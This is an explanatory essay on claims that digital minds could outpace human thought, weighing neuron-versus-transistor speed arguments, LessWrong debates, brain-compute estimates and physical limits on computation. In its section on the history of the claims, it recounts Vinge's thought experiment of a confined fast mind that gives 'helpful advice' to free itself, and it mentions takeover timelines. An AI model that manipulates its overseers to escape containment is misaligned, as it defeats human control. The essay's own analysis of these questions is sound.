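# Would a Digital Mind Outpace Human Thought? Claims of Faster Thinking, Exact Replay of Skills and Removal of Errors

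## What is claimed about the speed of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) distinguishes two kinds. An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a hypothetical simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can handle every kind of intellectual work and need not resemble a brain. Many writers on AI risk argue that either kind would soon overtake people after matching them, because computers have properties that brains lack. They often claim that a digital mind could think far faster than a person and repeat a learned skill exactly, any number of times, and that somebody, perhaps the mind itself, could delete its mistakes.

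Speed matters most in arguments about catastrophe. People control a dangerous system by noticing what it does, understanding it and responding, which they can do only at human speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, which would fit more than nineteen thousand years of thought into a week. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes a similar point with slow-motion footage of people. Sotala is more guarded. He considers it prudent to plan for a takeover within weeks or hours, because that case leaves the least time to prepare, but thinks digital minds that develop over decades could be dangerous too.

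### Two meanings of "fast"

Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to fill in a form, and so finishes 48 in an eight-hour day. An office with ten thousand such clerks finishes 480,000 a day, but each form still takes ten minutes. The extra clerks increase throughput, the total work done in a given time, ten-thousandfold without reducing latency, the delay on each item.

Now suppose a case needs 48 forms in a row, each of which uses the answer on the one before. The big office takes a full day, as long as one clerk would, because only one of its 10,000 clerks can work at a time. A clerk who worked ten times as fast would finish in 48 minutes. That clerk has greater serial speed, which is how quickly a worker gets through steps that must follow one another.

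Wall-clock time is the time an ordinary clock shows. Subjective time is wall-clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, which is how many times faster than a person the system does the same thinking. If the fast clerk has a speed-up factor of 10 and waits an hour for a reply from another department, the wait is ten hours of subjective time. With a factor of 10,000, the same hour would be more than a year. Subjective time measures how much thinking would fit into the delay, and the term implies nothing about whether a machine feels the wait.

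Most of the large speed-up factors in this literature start from a comparison of neurons with transistors. A neuron is a brain cell that takes in signals from many other cells and, when they add up to enough, fires, sending a short electrical pulse down a fibre. A transistor is a microscopic switch on a chip, turned on or off by a voltage. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times a second. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for instance, use this gap to estimate that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people. But the gap doesn't directly show how much faster a digital mind would think, because one flip of a transistor does much less than one firing of a neuron, and the brain has billions of neurons working at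 once.

Language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, read and write text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a huge set of numbers adjusted gradually during training. To write one token, the computer does a forward pass: it runs the text so far through the network, combining it with the weights at each stage, until it produces a prediction for the next token. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a 750-word answer ordinarily takes about a thousand forward passes, one after another, like the case with 48 forms. A company that answers a million customers at once runs a great many of these chains in parallel, which gives it immense throughput but doesn't get any single customer an answer sooner.

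### What the holders of the claims actually say

Sotala makes a very modest claim about faster thinking. A mind with twice the serial power of a human brain might experience two seconds for every one that passes for a person, and think twice as many thoughts in that time. Even a 10 per cent advantage would give the mind more than an extra month over a year, which Sotala thinks is enough to outcompete a rival with the same skills and resources. Extra parallel power may not make the mind any quicker, but it could let the mind follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision.

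The claim that a digital mind would think faster than a human does not require it to be cleverer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a mind that is only faster a "speed superintelligence", which doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *technological singularity* paraphrases as an AI that functions like a human mind but much faster. Bostrom separates this from "collective superintelligence", in which a large number of reasoners coordinate well enough to achieve far more than any of them could alone. People who claim digital minds would be faster do not agree on how much faster, and a 10 per cent advantage needs very different evidence from a millionfold one.

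The second claim is based on the fact that a digital computer's state is data, which anyone with access can copy without loss. Sotala, following the researcher Carl Shulman, describes saving an upload while it is rested and keen, then deleting the running copy when it tires and starting the saved one again. A mind that had mastered a skill could also share it with all the others, to the extent that the skill can be separated from the rest of the mind as a module. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, reprints a passage in which Bostrom goes further, describing a billion copies of one program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He adds that this needs a standard format for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have.

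Strictly, these passages describe exact copies of the performer. Exact replay, a performance repeated with no variation, requires more than an exact copy. An upload restarted from the same rested state would have the same expertise, but would produce different work if given a different problem. If the mind makes some of its choices at random, its work may differ even on the same problem.

Sotala illustrates the third claim, the removal of errors, with a common mistake. When people are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, many in effect answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing so far. A digital mind might be able to edit the rule of thumb that causes this mistake. It might also create thousands or even millions of copies of itself, alter each one, test them all at length, and delete those that got worse or no better. Bostrom more modestly suggests that, because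 software is easier to experiment on than living tissue, one could add neurons to some area of an emulation's cortex, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened.

But being able to change anything in a digital mind does not mean knowing which change would remove a given mistake and leave everything else alone. Sotala concedes that overcoming biases and transferring skills both depend, to differing degrees, on digital minds being easy to understand and modify, and that an upload may be neither if scientists learn to simulate brains before they understand them. Self-editing can also go wrong. An upload that wanted to stop worrying about its friends dying could give itself the delusion that they live for ever, and might then see no reason to repair the damage.

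Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, mentions the far-fetched possibility of a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain, a being who was "literally slow". Anyone could still copy such a program perfectly. An upload could also run at a thousand times human speed but be impossible to correct, because nobody understood its wiring any better than a living brain's.

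A machine could also conceivably be fast without being exactly copyable. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes low-power analogue computers that learn by exploiting the quirks of their own hardware. When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost unless a newer machine has already learned to imitate the older one's outputs, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. Nothing in this design rules out a fast machine, but it would have to teach its successors much as people do. The claims of exact replay and error removal can also conflict, because copying reproduces mistakes as well as skills, and every copy keeps making the same mistake until someone finds a fix.

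### Where the claims come from

Speed plays a small part in the oldest of the well-known arguments. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design a better machine, and Good called what followed an "intelligence explosion". The argument depends on how good the designs are, so a slow machine could in principle start the explosion.

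Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and thought their pulse rate might be about a million times the brain's. He concluded that even this probably wouldn't be enough, which is nearly the opposite of what later writers would conclude. The human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, so the machine would have to be "ultraparallel" as well. Good was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain must use some of its activity to compensate, so a machine with dependable parts might need fewer operations.

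Vinge used a thought experiment about speed to challenge the proposal that people could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up and only inspect its results. If you were confined to your house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than you, Vinge argued, then over some years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Yet Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the kind that mattered most. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would produce a single human insight. If a mind cannot solve a problem at all, running it faster may only make it fail sooner. Vinge also complained that most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and much of it still does.

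A further step was to let speed feed on itself. Sotala traces this "speed explosion" to Ray Solomonoff (1985), Yudkowsky (1996) and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), whose broader argument runs from machines that match people to machines that surpass them and then to machines far beyond. Yudkowsky's version takes only a few lines, which Laurel Papworth's blog reproduces. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and then suppose that AIs running on those computers take over the research. Two years after they reach human level, their speed doubles. The next two years of research now take them one year on the wall clock, the two after that take six months, then three months, and so on. The intervals add up to a finite total:

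2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In this calculation, then, speed becomes infinite four years after the AIs match people. That requires the whole two years to consist of thinking, which faster computers can shorten. If three months of it is spent building the new machines, and that time stays fixed, the intervals shrink towards three months. Speed then ends up doubling about four times a year but never becomes infinite. Sotala likewise expected the process to continue until it reached some bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers, or a fundamental barrier.

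By the 2010s, the single argument about speed had grown into lists of advantages. Sotala's survey sorts the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning that a machine might escape. Bostrom lists ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. Speed comes first in both lists.

The most recent catalogue is *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2026 paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind. It tabulates six advantages that grow as computers improve: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory size, the freedom to move from one computer to another, lossless replication, and the sharing of experience. Genewein and colleagues note that more computing power can speed up thinking through depth, meaning faster sequential steps, or through breadth,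 meaning more work in parallel, and their table puts both in one row. Lossless replication covers a system's memories as well as its code. Other systems can also store a system's experience and replay it for training any number of times, though the paper cautions that watching a record of another's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make one's own.

The table has no row for the removal of errors. The closest thing to it is the ability to back up and restore a system, which undoes whatever went wrong after the backup but also brings back every mistake the system had already learned. The table covers only advantages that grow with computing power, and finding a mistake may depend more on understanding than on hardware, so the omission doesn't rule out error removal as an advantage.

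Genewein and colleagues also include speed in their working definition of superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This factor of ten is much smaller than Vinge's factor of a million but, unlike Vinge's, it measures the total time taken to finish the work, including all delays.

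## The argument from the speed of neurons and transistors

The estimate that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than people combines three numbers. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second. An unusually fast neuron fires, or "spikes", about a hundred times a second. The third number is the allowance that Yudkowsky and Soares make in *If Anyone Builds It*, 1,000 transistor operations for each spike:

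1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

Bostrom's older, simpler comparison, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, set a neuron's peak rate of about 200 spikes a second against a microprocessor's clock rate (its basic switching cycles per second) of about two billion. The microprocessor's rate was ten million times higher. With an allowance of 1,000 operations per spike, Bostrom's figures also give a factor of 10,000, so the two estimates differ only in the allowance. Yudkowsky and Soares picked 1,000 as an illustration, and nobody measured it. An allowance of 100 would give a factor of 100,000, and an allowance of a million would give a factor of ten.

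Bostrom used the speed gap to argue that brains must be bad at long chains of steps, not to work out how fast a machine would think. Whatever a brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen, so it has to rely on billions of neurons working at once. Many useful algorithms don't split into steps that can run at the same time.

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares later explained what the 1,000 operations stand for. They start with a deliberately naive model in which each neuron is either firing or not. Transistors could store the pattern of firing, and hard-wired circuits could compute the next one. The device would run at the speed of its transistors, but they concede it probably wouldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes vary in strength and rise and fall at different rates, and a device with fixed wiring couldn't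 learn.

They then suppose that hundreds of transistors record how strongly one neuron is firing, and that these must change state 1,000 times in a row for each spike, because the pulse goes through 999 interactions on its way and each affects the next. The machine would still process spikes 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. Using more transistors in parallel would not change this figure, because the 1,000 is the number of steps in sequence.

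The allowance covers only the signal a neuron sends, not the process that determines whether it fires, which is arguably the harder part to imitate. Yudkowsky and Soares say scientists have no consensus on how many transistors it would take to imitate that process. They would be surprised if it needed a chain of well over a thousand flips, since biology tends to compute in parallel, but that general tendency is the only evidence they offer.

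### Erdil's objection

The best-known objection predates the book. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 January 2024, Ege Erdil criticized the general habit of comparing processors' clock rates with neurons' firing rates. When a reader doubted that anyone reasoned this way, Erdil pointed to Yudkowsky, who had used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson.

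Erdil starts by noting that a chip does very little in one clock tick. AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), whose clocks tick about a billion times a second. On Nvidia's A100, reading a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A language model's main operation is matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies lists of numbers by a large grid of weights and adds up the results. An A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently.

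A language model is built in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Erdil assumes about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in a row in each:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per forward pass

That is 50 tokens a second for any one piece of text, which Erdil calls not too far from human reading speed. The chip's clock ticks about 20 million times per token.

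Erdil then compares total computation, estimating that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The H100, the A100's successor, does about as many but draws 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. A forward pass of a leading model took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations at the time, so a brain's worth of computing could have produced 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and that throughput is a better measure than clock rate. By that measure, it would be reasonable to call AI cognition faster if the world's AIs together did far more operations than the world's eight billion people, who do about 8 × 10²⁴ a second.

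The criticism of comparing clock rates is right, but the conclusion about throughput goes too far. Ten thousand clerks can't finish 48 forms that must be completed in order any sooner than one clerk can, and whether a danger unfolds faster than people can respond depends on serial speed. A commenter on Erdil's post similarly objected that serial speed would accelerate history more directly than throughput would. Another pointed out that a single neural spike, like a single GPU clock tick, isn't a useful piece of thinking, so it is unfair to discount only the ticks.

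Erdil did have good reason to look beyond the delay per token, because speed trades off against quality. A model with fewer layers writes faster but worse. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but was more likely to solve a hard problem. At 50 tokens a second, a model wrote about 20 times faster than a typist, while computers multiply numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Erdil argued that the word "faster" can't usefully describe both differences.

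### How the figures have aged

Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds is for a multiplication that uses an A100 economically, and an operator who cares more about speed can make it faster. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt had already estimated that splitting each multiplication among 512 to 2,048 A100s would cut the time to 4 or 5 microseconds. A model with 160 multiplications in a row would then take about 0.7 milliseconds per forward pass and produce about 1,400 tokens a second. Steinhardt notes that a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read one word.

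Steinhardt mostly ignored the delay in passing results between chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, included it and found it to be the main obstacle to faster output. Adding chips cuts the time for arithmetic and for reading the weights, but the chips have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, which takes longer with more chips. Past some number, extra chips make the model slower. For five well-known large models on H100s, Erdil calculated maximum speeds of 106 to 215 tokens a second, two to four times the 2024 figure. These speeds include the gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass.

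Earlier models were also slow partly because there was little demand for faster output. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of the same work, ten tokens a second used to be good enough because people were reading the output as it appeared. That stopped being enough once models began to reason at length and to work as agents. Software also caused some of the slowness. In tests for Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B* (2025), two popular programs for running models reached at most half the rate at which an H100 can fetch weights, because they split each forward pass into about a hundred separate jobs.

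So 50 tokens a second was a fair description of early 2024, but not a fixed limit. The same figures allow a fairer, step-by-step comparison with the brain if one matrix multiplication does roughly the job of one round of neurons firing. That is a big assumption, because a unit in a language model is much simpler than a neuron. Fast neurons take ten milliseconds per round, so a GPU that takes 100 microseconds per multiplication is a hundred times faster, and one that takes Steinhardt's 4 or 5 microseconds is 2,000 to 2,500 times faster. On this assumption, even Erdil's numbers make the hardware much faster per step than the brain, though far less than ten million times faster.

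### The exchange of September 2025

Debate over the argument resumed when *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. One critic called the book's 10,000-fold passage an "egregious error" and another called it "utterly false". Max Harms, who writes about AI safety, posted the passage on LessWrong in September 2025 and asked what exactly was wrong with it.

Harms's own doubt was that moving information around may take a machine longer than switching does, although signals still travel far faster in wires than in nerves. The main complaint was that a spike represents much more computation than the book allows. According to Harms, twice the work takes twice the time on a machine of fixed size, but if the machine can grow enough to run everything in parallel that can be, the extra work needs more hardware and no more time. Harms also warned that a machine that imitates neurons quickly won't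 necessarily finish each thought sooner, since it may use the spare time to think more deeply.

Much of the disagreement was about what "1,000 transistor operations" meant. One critic took it to mean the total number of operations. A neuron has about 1,000 synapses, the junctions where it receives signals from other neurons. Even at one arithmetic operation per synapse, a spike involves 1,000 arithmetic operations, and each takes many transistor flips, so the critic argued that the true number must be well over 1,000 and might run to billions. A defender replied that the phrase must mean 1,000 consecutive clock cycles, with any number of transistors working in each cycle. A multiplication takes around eight cycles, so more than a hundred could be done in sequence. The critic accepted this reading but thought it made the claim much less impressive, because the claim now described the top serial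 speed of an AI that might need a large cluster of GPUs. The critic didn't see why such an AI would outwit human society.

Another participant tried to estimate the work directly, assuming 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and treating one round of firing as the multiplication of two 7,000 by 7,000 grids of numbers. This requires about 700 billion operations, which would take an H100 about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles. That is a thousand times the book's allowance. The participant offered this as an objection, but the H100 would still be ten times faster than the neurons, which take ten milliseconds.

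As somebody pointed out, the estimate wrongly treats the neurons' current state as a grid of numbers rather than a single list of 7,000. The correct calculation takes 7,000 times less arithmetic, about 100 million operations. An H100 would spend most of its time fetching the 49 million weights, which takes about 30 microseconds at two bytes per weight and the chip's top rate of 3.3 terabytes a second. That is some 300 times faster than the neurons, but it is still tens of thousands of clock cycles, so an ordinary GPU far exceeds the allowance of 1,000 even after the correction. Only a machine that stored each weight beside the circuit that used it might stay within that allowance.

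Another defence compared power densities instead of counting operations. A 2024 reply to Erdil's post estimated that a fast processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, assuming it is a millimetre thick, and a brain about 0.01. Chip designers usually use extra power to run the clock faster. On this argument, the brain looks like a processor that biology has limited to a very slow speed, and its algorithm could run much faster on silicon. In 2025 the defender put the gap at a factor of roughly 10,000 and thought it no coincidence that this matched the book's figure, but the 2024 figures give a factor of 100,000.

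The bigger problem is that power density measures how much power a device uses in a given space, not how much thinking it does with that power. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of arithmetic. Another participant in the 2025 discussion argued that the brain is slow because it has to run on about 20 watts, and that running a very large memory slowly is the most efficient use of that power. A high power density does show that silicon can run fast, but not that the speed-up would be 10,000-fold or any other particular number.

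Even so, it was the power-density argument that persuaded the critic who had said "utterly false" to withdraw the objection and accept that the book's argument was right in direction. The point about steps in sequence would have been a better reason.

### How much computing a brain does

Erdil's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second is close to the central estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. The most important of Carlsmith's four methods was to add up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith also scaled up from a part of the brain that software can already imitate, calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and considered how much information the brain's parts exchange.

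Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, found it plausible that matching the human brain would take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough with the right software, and a more efficient method than the brain's might need far less. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

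Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low. They multiply the number of synapses by the rate of firing, which treats dendrites, the branches that carry signals into a neuron, as passive cables. But dendrites produce spikes of their own, which can amplify signals in neighbouring branches. Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small two-layer neural network, and believed that such discoveries should raise the estimates by many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith, writing five years later, thought the arguments for lower estimates were stronger.

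None of these estimates fixes the speed of a digital mind, but they do indicate what speed would cost. A mind that runs 10,000 times faster has to do 10,000 times as much work in each second of wall-clock time. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so the minimum number of chips would be:

| Operations per second for one brain | H100s at human speed | H100s at 10,000 times human speed |
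|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | one hundredth of a chip | 100 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 1 million |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 10 billion |

The table assumes perfect efficiency and no delay between chips. On real H100s, that delay would rule out the right-hand column, however many chips were used. The table still shows why both sides of the argument are partly right. The length of the chain of steps and the supply of computing each limit a mind's speed, and the mind can go no faster than the lower limit. Good's 1965 call for an "ultraparallel" machine rested on the same point.

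### How long a chain of steps a neuron needs

With enough hardware, then, the figure of 10,000 depends on one unknown, the number of sequential steps needed to reproduce a neuron's "decision" to fire. In the simplest model, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. According to Dettmers, most neurons in the cerebrum, the main seat of intelligence, have between 5,000 and 15,000 synapses. Adding 10,000 numbers one at a time would take about 10,000 steps, but a circuit can add them in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, and so on, finishing in only 14 rounds. One reply to Erdil made the same point about matrix multiplication, where the number of steps that must be done in sequence grows only with the logarithm of the matrix's size.

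At eight clock cycles each, the initial multiplication and the rounds that follow take about 120 cycles for the simple neuron, well within the allowance of 1,000. Dendrites greatly increase the total amount of work but lengthen the chain of steps much less. If Dettmers is right that a neuron resembles a two-layer network, the chain becomes two or three times longer and still fits within the allowance.

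The allowance may be too small, because a neuron's voltage changes continuously between spikes and each moment depends on the one before. If a faithful imitation had to follow those changes through a hundred intervals per spike, at 120 cycles each, it would need 12,000 cycles in sequence, and the speed-up would drop from 10,000 to about 800. Nobody in this debate cites a measurement that would settle how short the intervals have to be, or whether a shortcut would give the same result.

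The speed-up disappears only if one spike needs ten million cycles run one after another, and nothing in the debate makes that look likely. So the argument gives decent support to the claim that somebody could in principle build a machine that does a brain's kind of processing hundreds or thousands of times faster than a brain. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, makes the general point that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. The figure of 10,000 is a guess within the plausible range.

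The argument is much weaker as a prediction of what people will build. Yudkowsky and Soares write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster than human minds on computing hardware that existed in 2025. The transistors existed then, but nobody had built a machine with separate circuits for every neuron. In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated the silicon needed for an equivalent machine, one that gives each weight in a language model its own multiplier. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would take as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. The engineer thought such a machine could run one to two million times faster than a brain. Erdil doubted this, partly because signals need time to cross anything so large. The engineer also expected that nobody would build it, because the same silicon and power earn far more when slower systems share them.

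The first machines to match people may not be brain emulations, in which case we can't infer much about their speed from the number of steps the brain takes in sequence. A different algorithm might need fewer steps than the brain, or vastly more. Fast hardware even makes inefficient algorithms more attractive, because a machine with quick steps can waste most of them and still keep pace with a person. This is roughly what happened in chess, where in 1997 it took a supercomputer, IBM's Deep Blue, to play at the world champion's level in ordinary playing time. Erdil points out that programs on home computers could reach the same standard only with orders of magnitude more time per move than the best human players had, although the computers' processors already ran millions of times faster than neurons fire.

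## Physical and engineering limits on fast thinking

Even with unlimited money for chips, a digital mind's speed would be limited because signals take time to travel between its parts and every operation uses energy, which turns into heat. These limits are fairly easy to calculate, and they allow much higher speeds than language models reach. Language models run below these limits because their chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

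### Distance

Light covers 300,000 kilometres a second, and no signal can go faster. In subjective time, the delay grows with the speed-up factor:

subjective delay = speed-up factor × distance ÷ speed of light

Light takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres, roughly the length of a large data centre. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience that as one second. A message halfway round the Earth takes 67 milliseconds, or about eighteen and a half subjective hours at that speed, and the reply takes just as long. At a 10,000-fold speed-up, the same message takes 11 subjective minutes each way. Optical fibre makes these delays about 50% longer, because light moves more slowly in glass.

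A fast mind could perhaps organise its work around slow exchanges with the outside world. Delays inside the machine are a bigger problem because they slow the thinking itself. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on LessWrong, puts the top speed of signals in nerve fibres at 100 metres a second. At that speed, a signal takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain. For a machine to have the same internal delay in subjective time, a signal must cross it in a millisecond divided by the speed-up factor. Even with signals travelling at the speed of light, the machine could be 30 metres across for a 10,000-fold speed-up, but only 30 centimetres across for a million-fold one. A bigger machine might still think fast, but its parts would have to do more work on their own between messages than the parts of a brain do.

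### Energy and heat

An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the central estimate for a brain. At the same efficiency, a mind's power consumption rises in step with its speed:

700 watts × 10,000 = 7 megawatts

700 watts × 1,000,000 = 700 megawatts

A modest data centre uses 7 megawatts, and 700 megawatts is most of the output of a typical nuclear reactor. If the brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second, both power requirements would be a hundred times higher.

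The energy per thought stays the same, though. An hour at 10,000 times human speed uses as much electricity as 10,000 hours at human speed, so the faster minds run, the fewer a fixed power supply can support. In the LessWrong discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a participant assumed 20 kilowatts for each human-level AI and calculated that all the power the world generates, at most five terawatts, would run 250 million of them. The same supply would run only 250 minds at a million times human speed.

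The figure of 7 megawatts also assumes that every chip does arithmetic all the time. A GPU keeps its weights in memory chips a few centimetres from the processor, and moving the weights between them takes energy too. Cannell estimated that moving a brain's worth of connection strengths three centimetres, a hundred times a second, would take 300 kilowatts at ordinary human speed. At 10,000 times human speed, that becomes 3 gigawatts. An operator can share this energy use among many copies of one mind running on the same weights, but a single mind running alone needs all of it. Brains avoid the problem because a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place.

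All this power ends up as heat, which a coolant has to carry away. A kilogram of water absorbs about 210 kilojoules as it warms by 50°C, so removing 7 megawatts takes 33 kilograms of water a second, and removing 700 megawatts takes more than three tonnes. The 10,000-fold machine could spread its chips around a room 30 metres wide, which would be dense for a data centre but feasible. The million-fold machine would have to force more than three tonnes of water a second through a space the size of a beach ball, which nobody could do with present chips. A million-fold speed-up therefore needs hardware that gives off far less heat, or a mind whose parts can work for longer without exchanging signals.

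### How much of the heat is unavoidable

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, a single 0 or 1:

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) explains that this minimum exists because the laws of physics never destroy information. When a computer erases a bit, the information moves into the random motion of nearby molecules. Ordinary logic circuits erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and the inputs can't always be worked out from the output.

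Present chips give off far more heat than this minimum. A transistor of the 5-nanometre generation releases about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025), or about 35,000 times the minimum. If all of a chip's heat fell by that factor, the million-fold mind would need 20 kilowatts instead of 700 megawatts.

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing and so in principle need not give off any heat. Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. But real computers make mistakes, and getting rid of a wrong bit means erasing it, which gives off at least Landauer's minimum amount of heat.

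### Cannell's case that the brain is near a limit

Cannell thinks practical machines need far more energy than Landauer's minimum, and that the brain comes within about a factor of ten of the best that any computer of its size could do. A switch that flips reliably needs about 50 times the minimum energy. Wires need energy too. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile uses energy to pass a bit along. This gives a minimum of 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, about what the wires on real chips use. By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs up to a watt. Its synapses, which in Cannell's account multiply signals by moving roughly 100,000 charged particles each time, need up to another watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts.

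On this view, which a participant in the 2025 discussion also argued for, the brain is slow because going faster would take too much power. A device with the brain's layout and efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top firing rate of about a thousand spikes a second, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. Without cooling, its surface at 10 megawatts would be hotter than the sun's. Cannell adds that a learner needs a large memory, even if a slow one, to store its experience.

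Another LessWrong user, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that these are engineering difficulties, not laws of thermodynamics. A machine can recover most of the energy in a reliable bit when erasing it. It could multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally using less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analogue synapse needs about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that the claim had always concerned only conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed to say so more carefully.

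A prize contest for checking Cannell's post attracted more than a hundred technical comments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the outcome. Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, objected to treating a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit to the next, because the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same moment. Another winner, spxtr, checked the supposed minimum energy against a real product, a coaxial cable 100 metres long. spxtr calculated that the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing 0.9 watts, or about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is more than 150 times below Cannell's lower figure. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, became much more sceptical of it.

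The cable shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of nature. It doesn't show how to build a better chip, because nobody can run coaxial cables between transistors, and spxtr agreed that engineering constraints keep the wires on chips at 10 to 100 femtojoules. Even if Cannell is right about everything, fast thinking would still be possible, and the power it required wouldn't be very high. A thousandfold speed-up would take 10 kilowatts, which would run only 14 H100s. A million-fold speed-up would take 10 megawatts, 70 times less than H100s would need. Cannell concluded only that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain with the same clock rate, and that artificial brain might be a million times faster than a living one.

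### Lloyd's ultimate limits

Lloyd wanted to know what physics would allow if engineering were no obstacle. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinct state to another, and the more energy the system has, the shorter that time is. This gives a limit for a whole computer:

maximum operations per second = 2E ÷ πħ

E is the computer's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules if all its mass counts as energy, so a one-kilogram computer could do at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. An H100 does 10¹⁵. Nobody will ever close most of that gap, because Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and keeping it free of errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the sun's power output. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit stored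 on each atomic nucleus, which could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, still 10²⁵ times as many as an H100.

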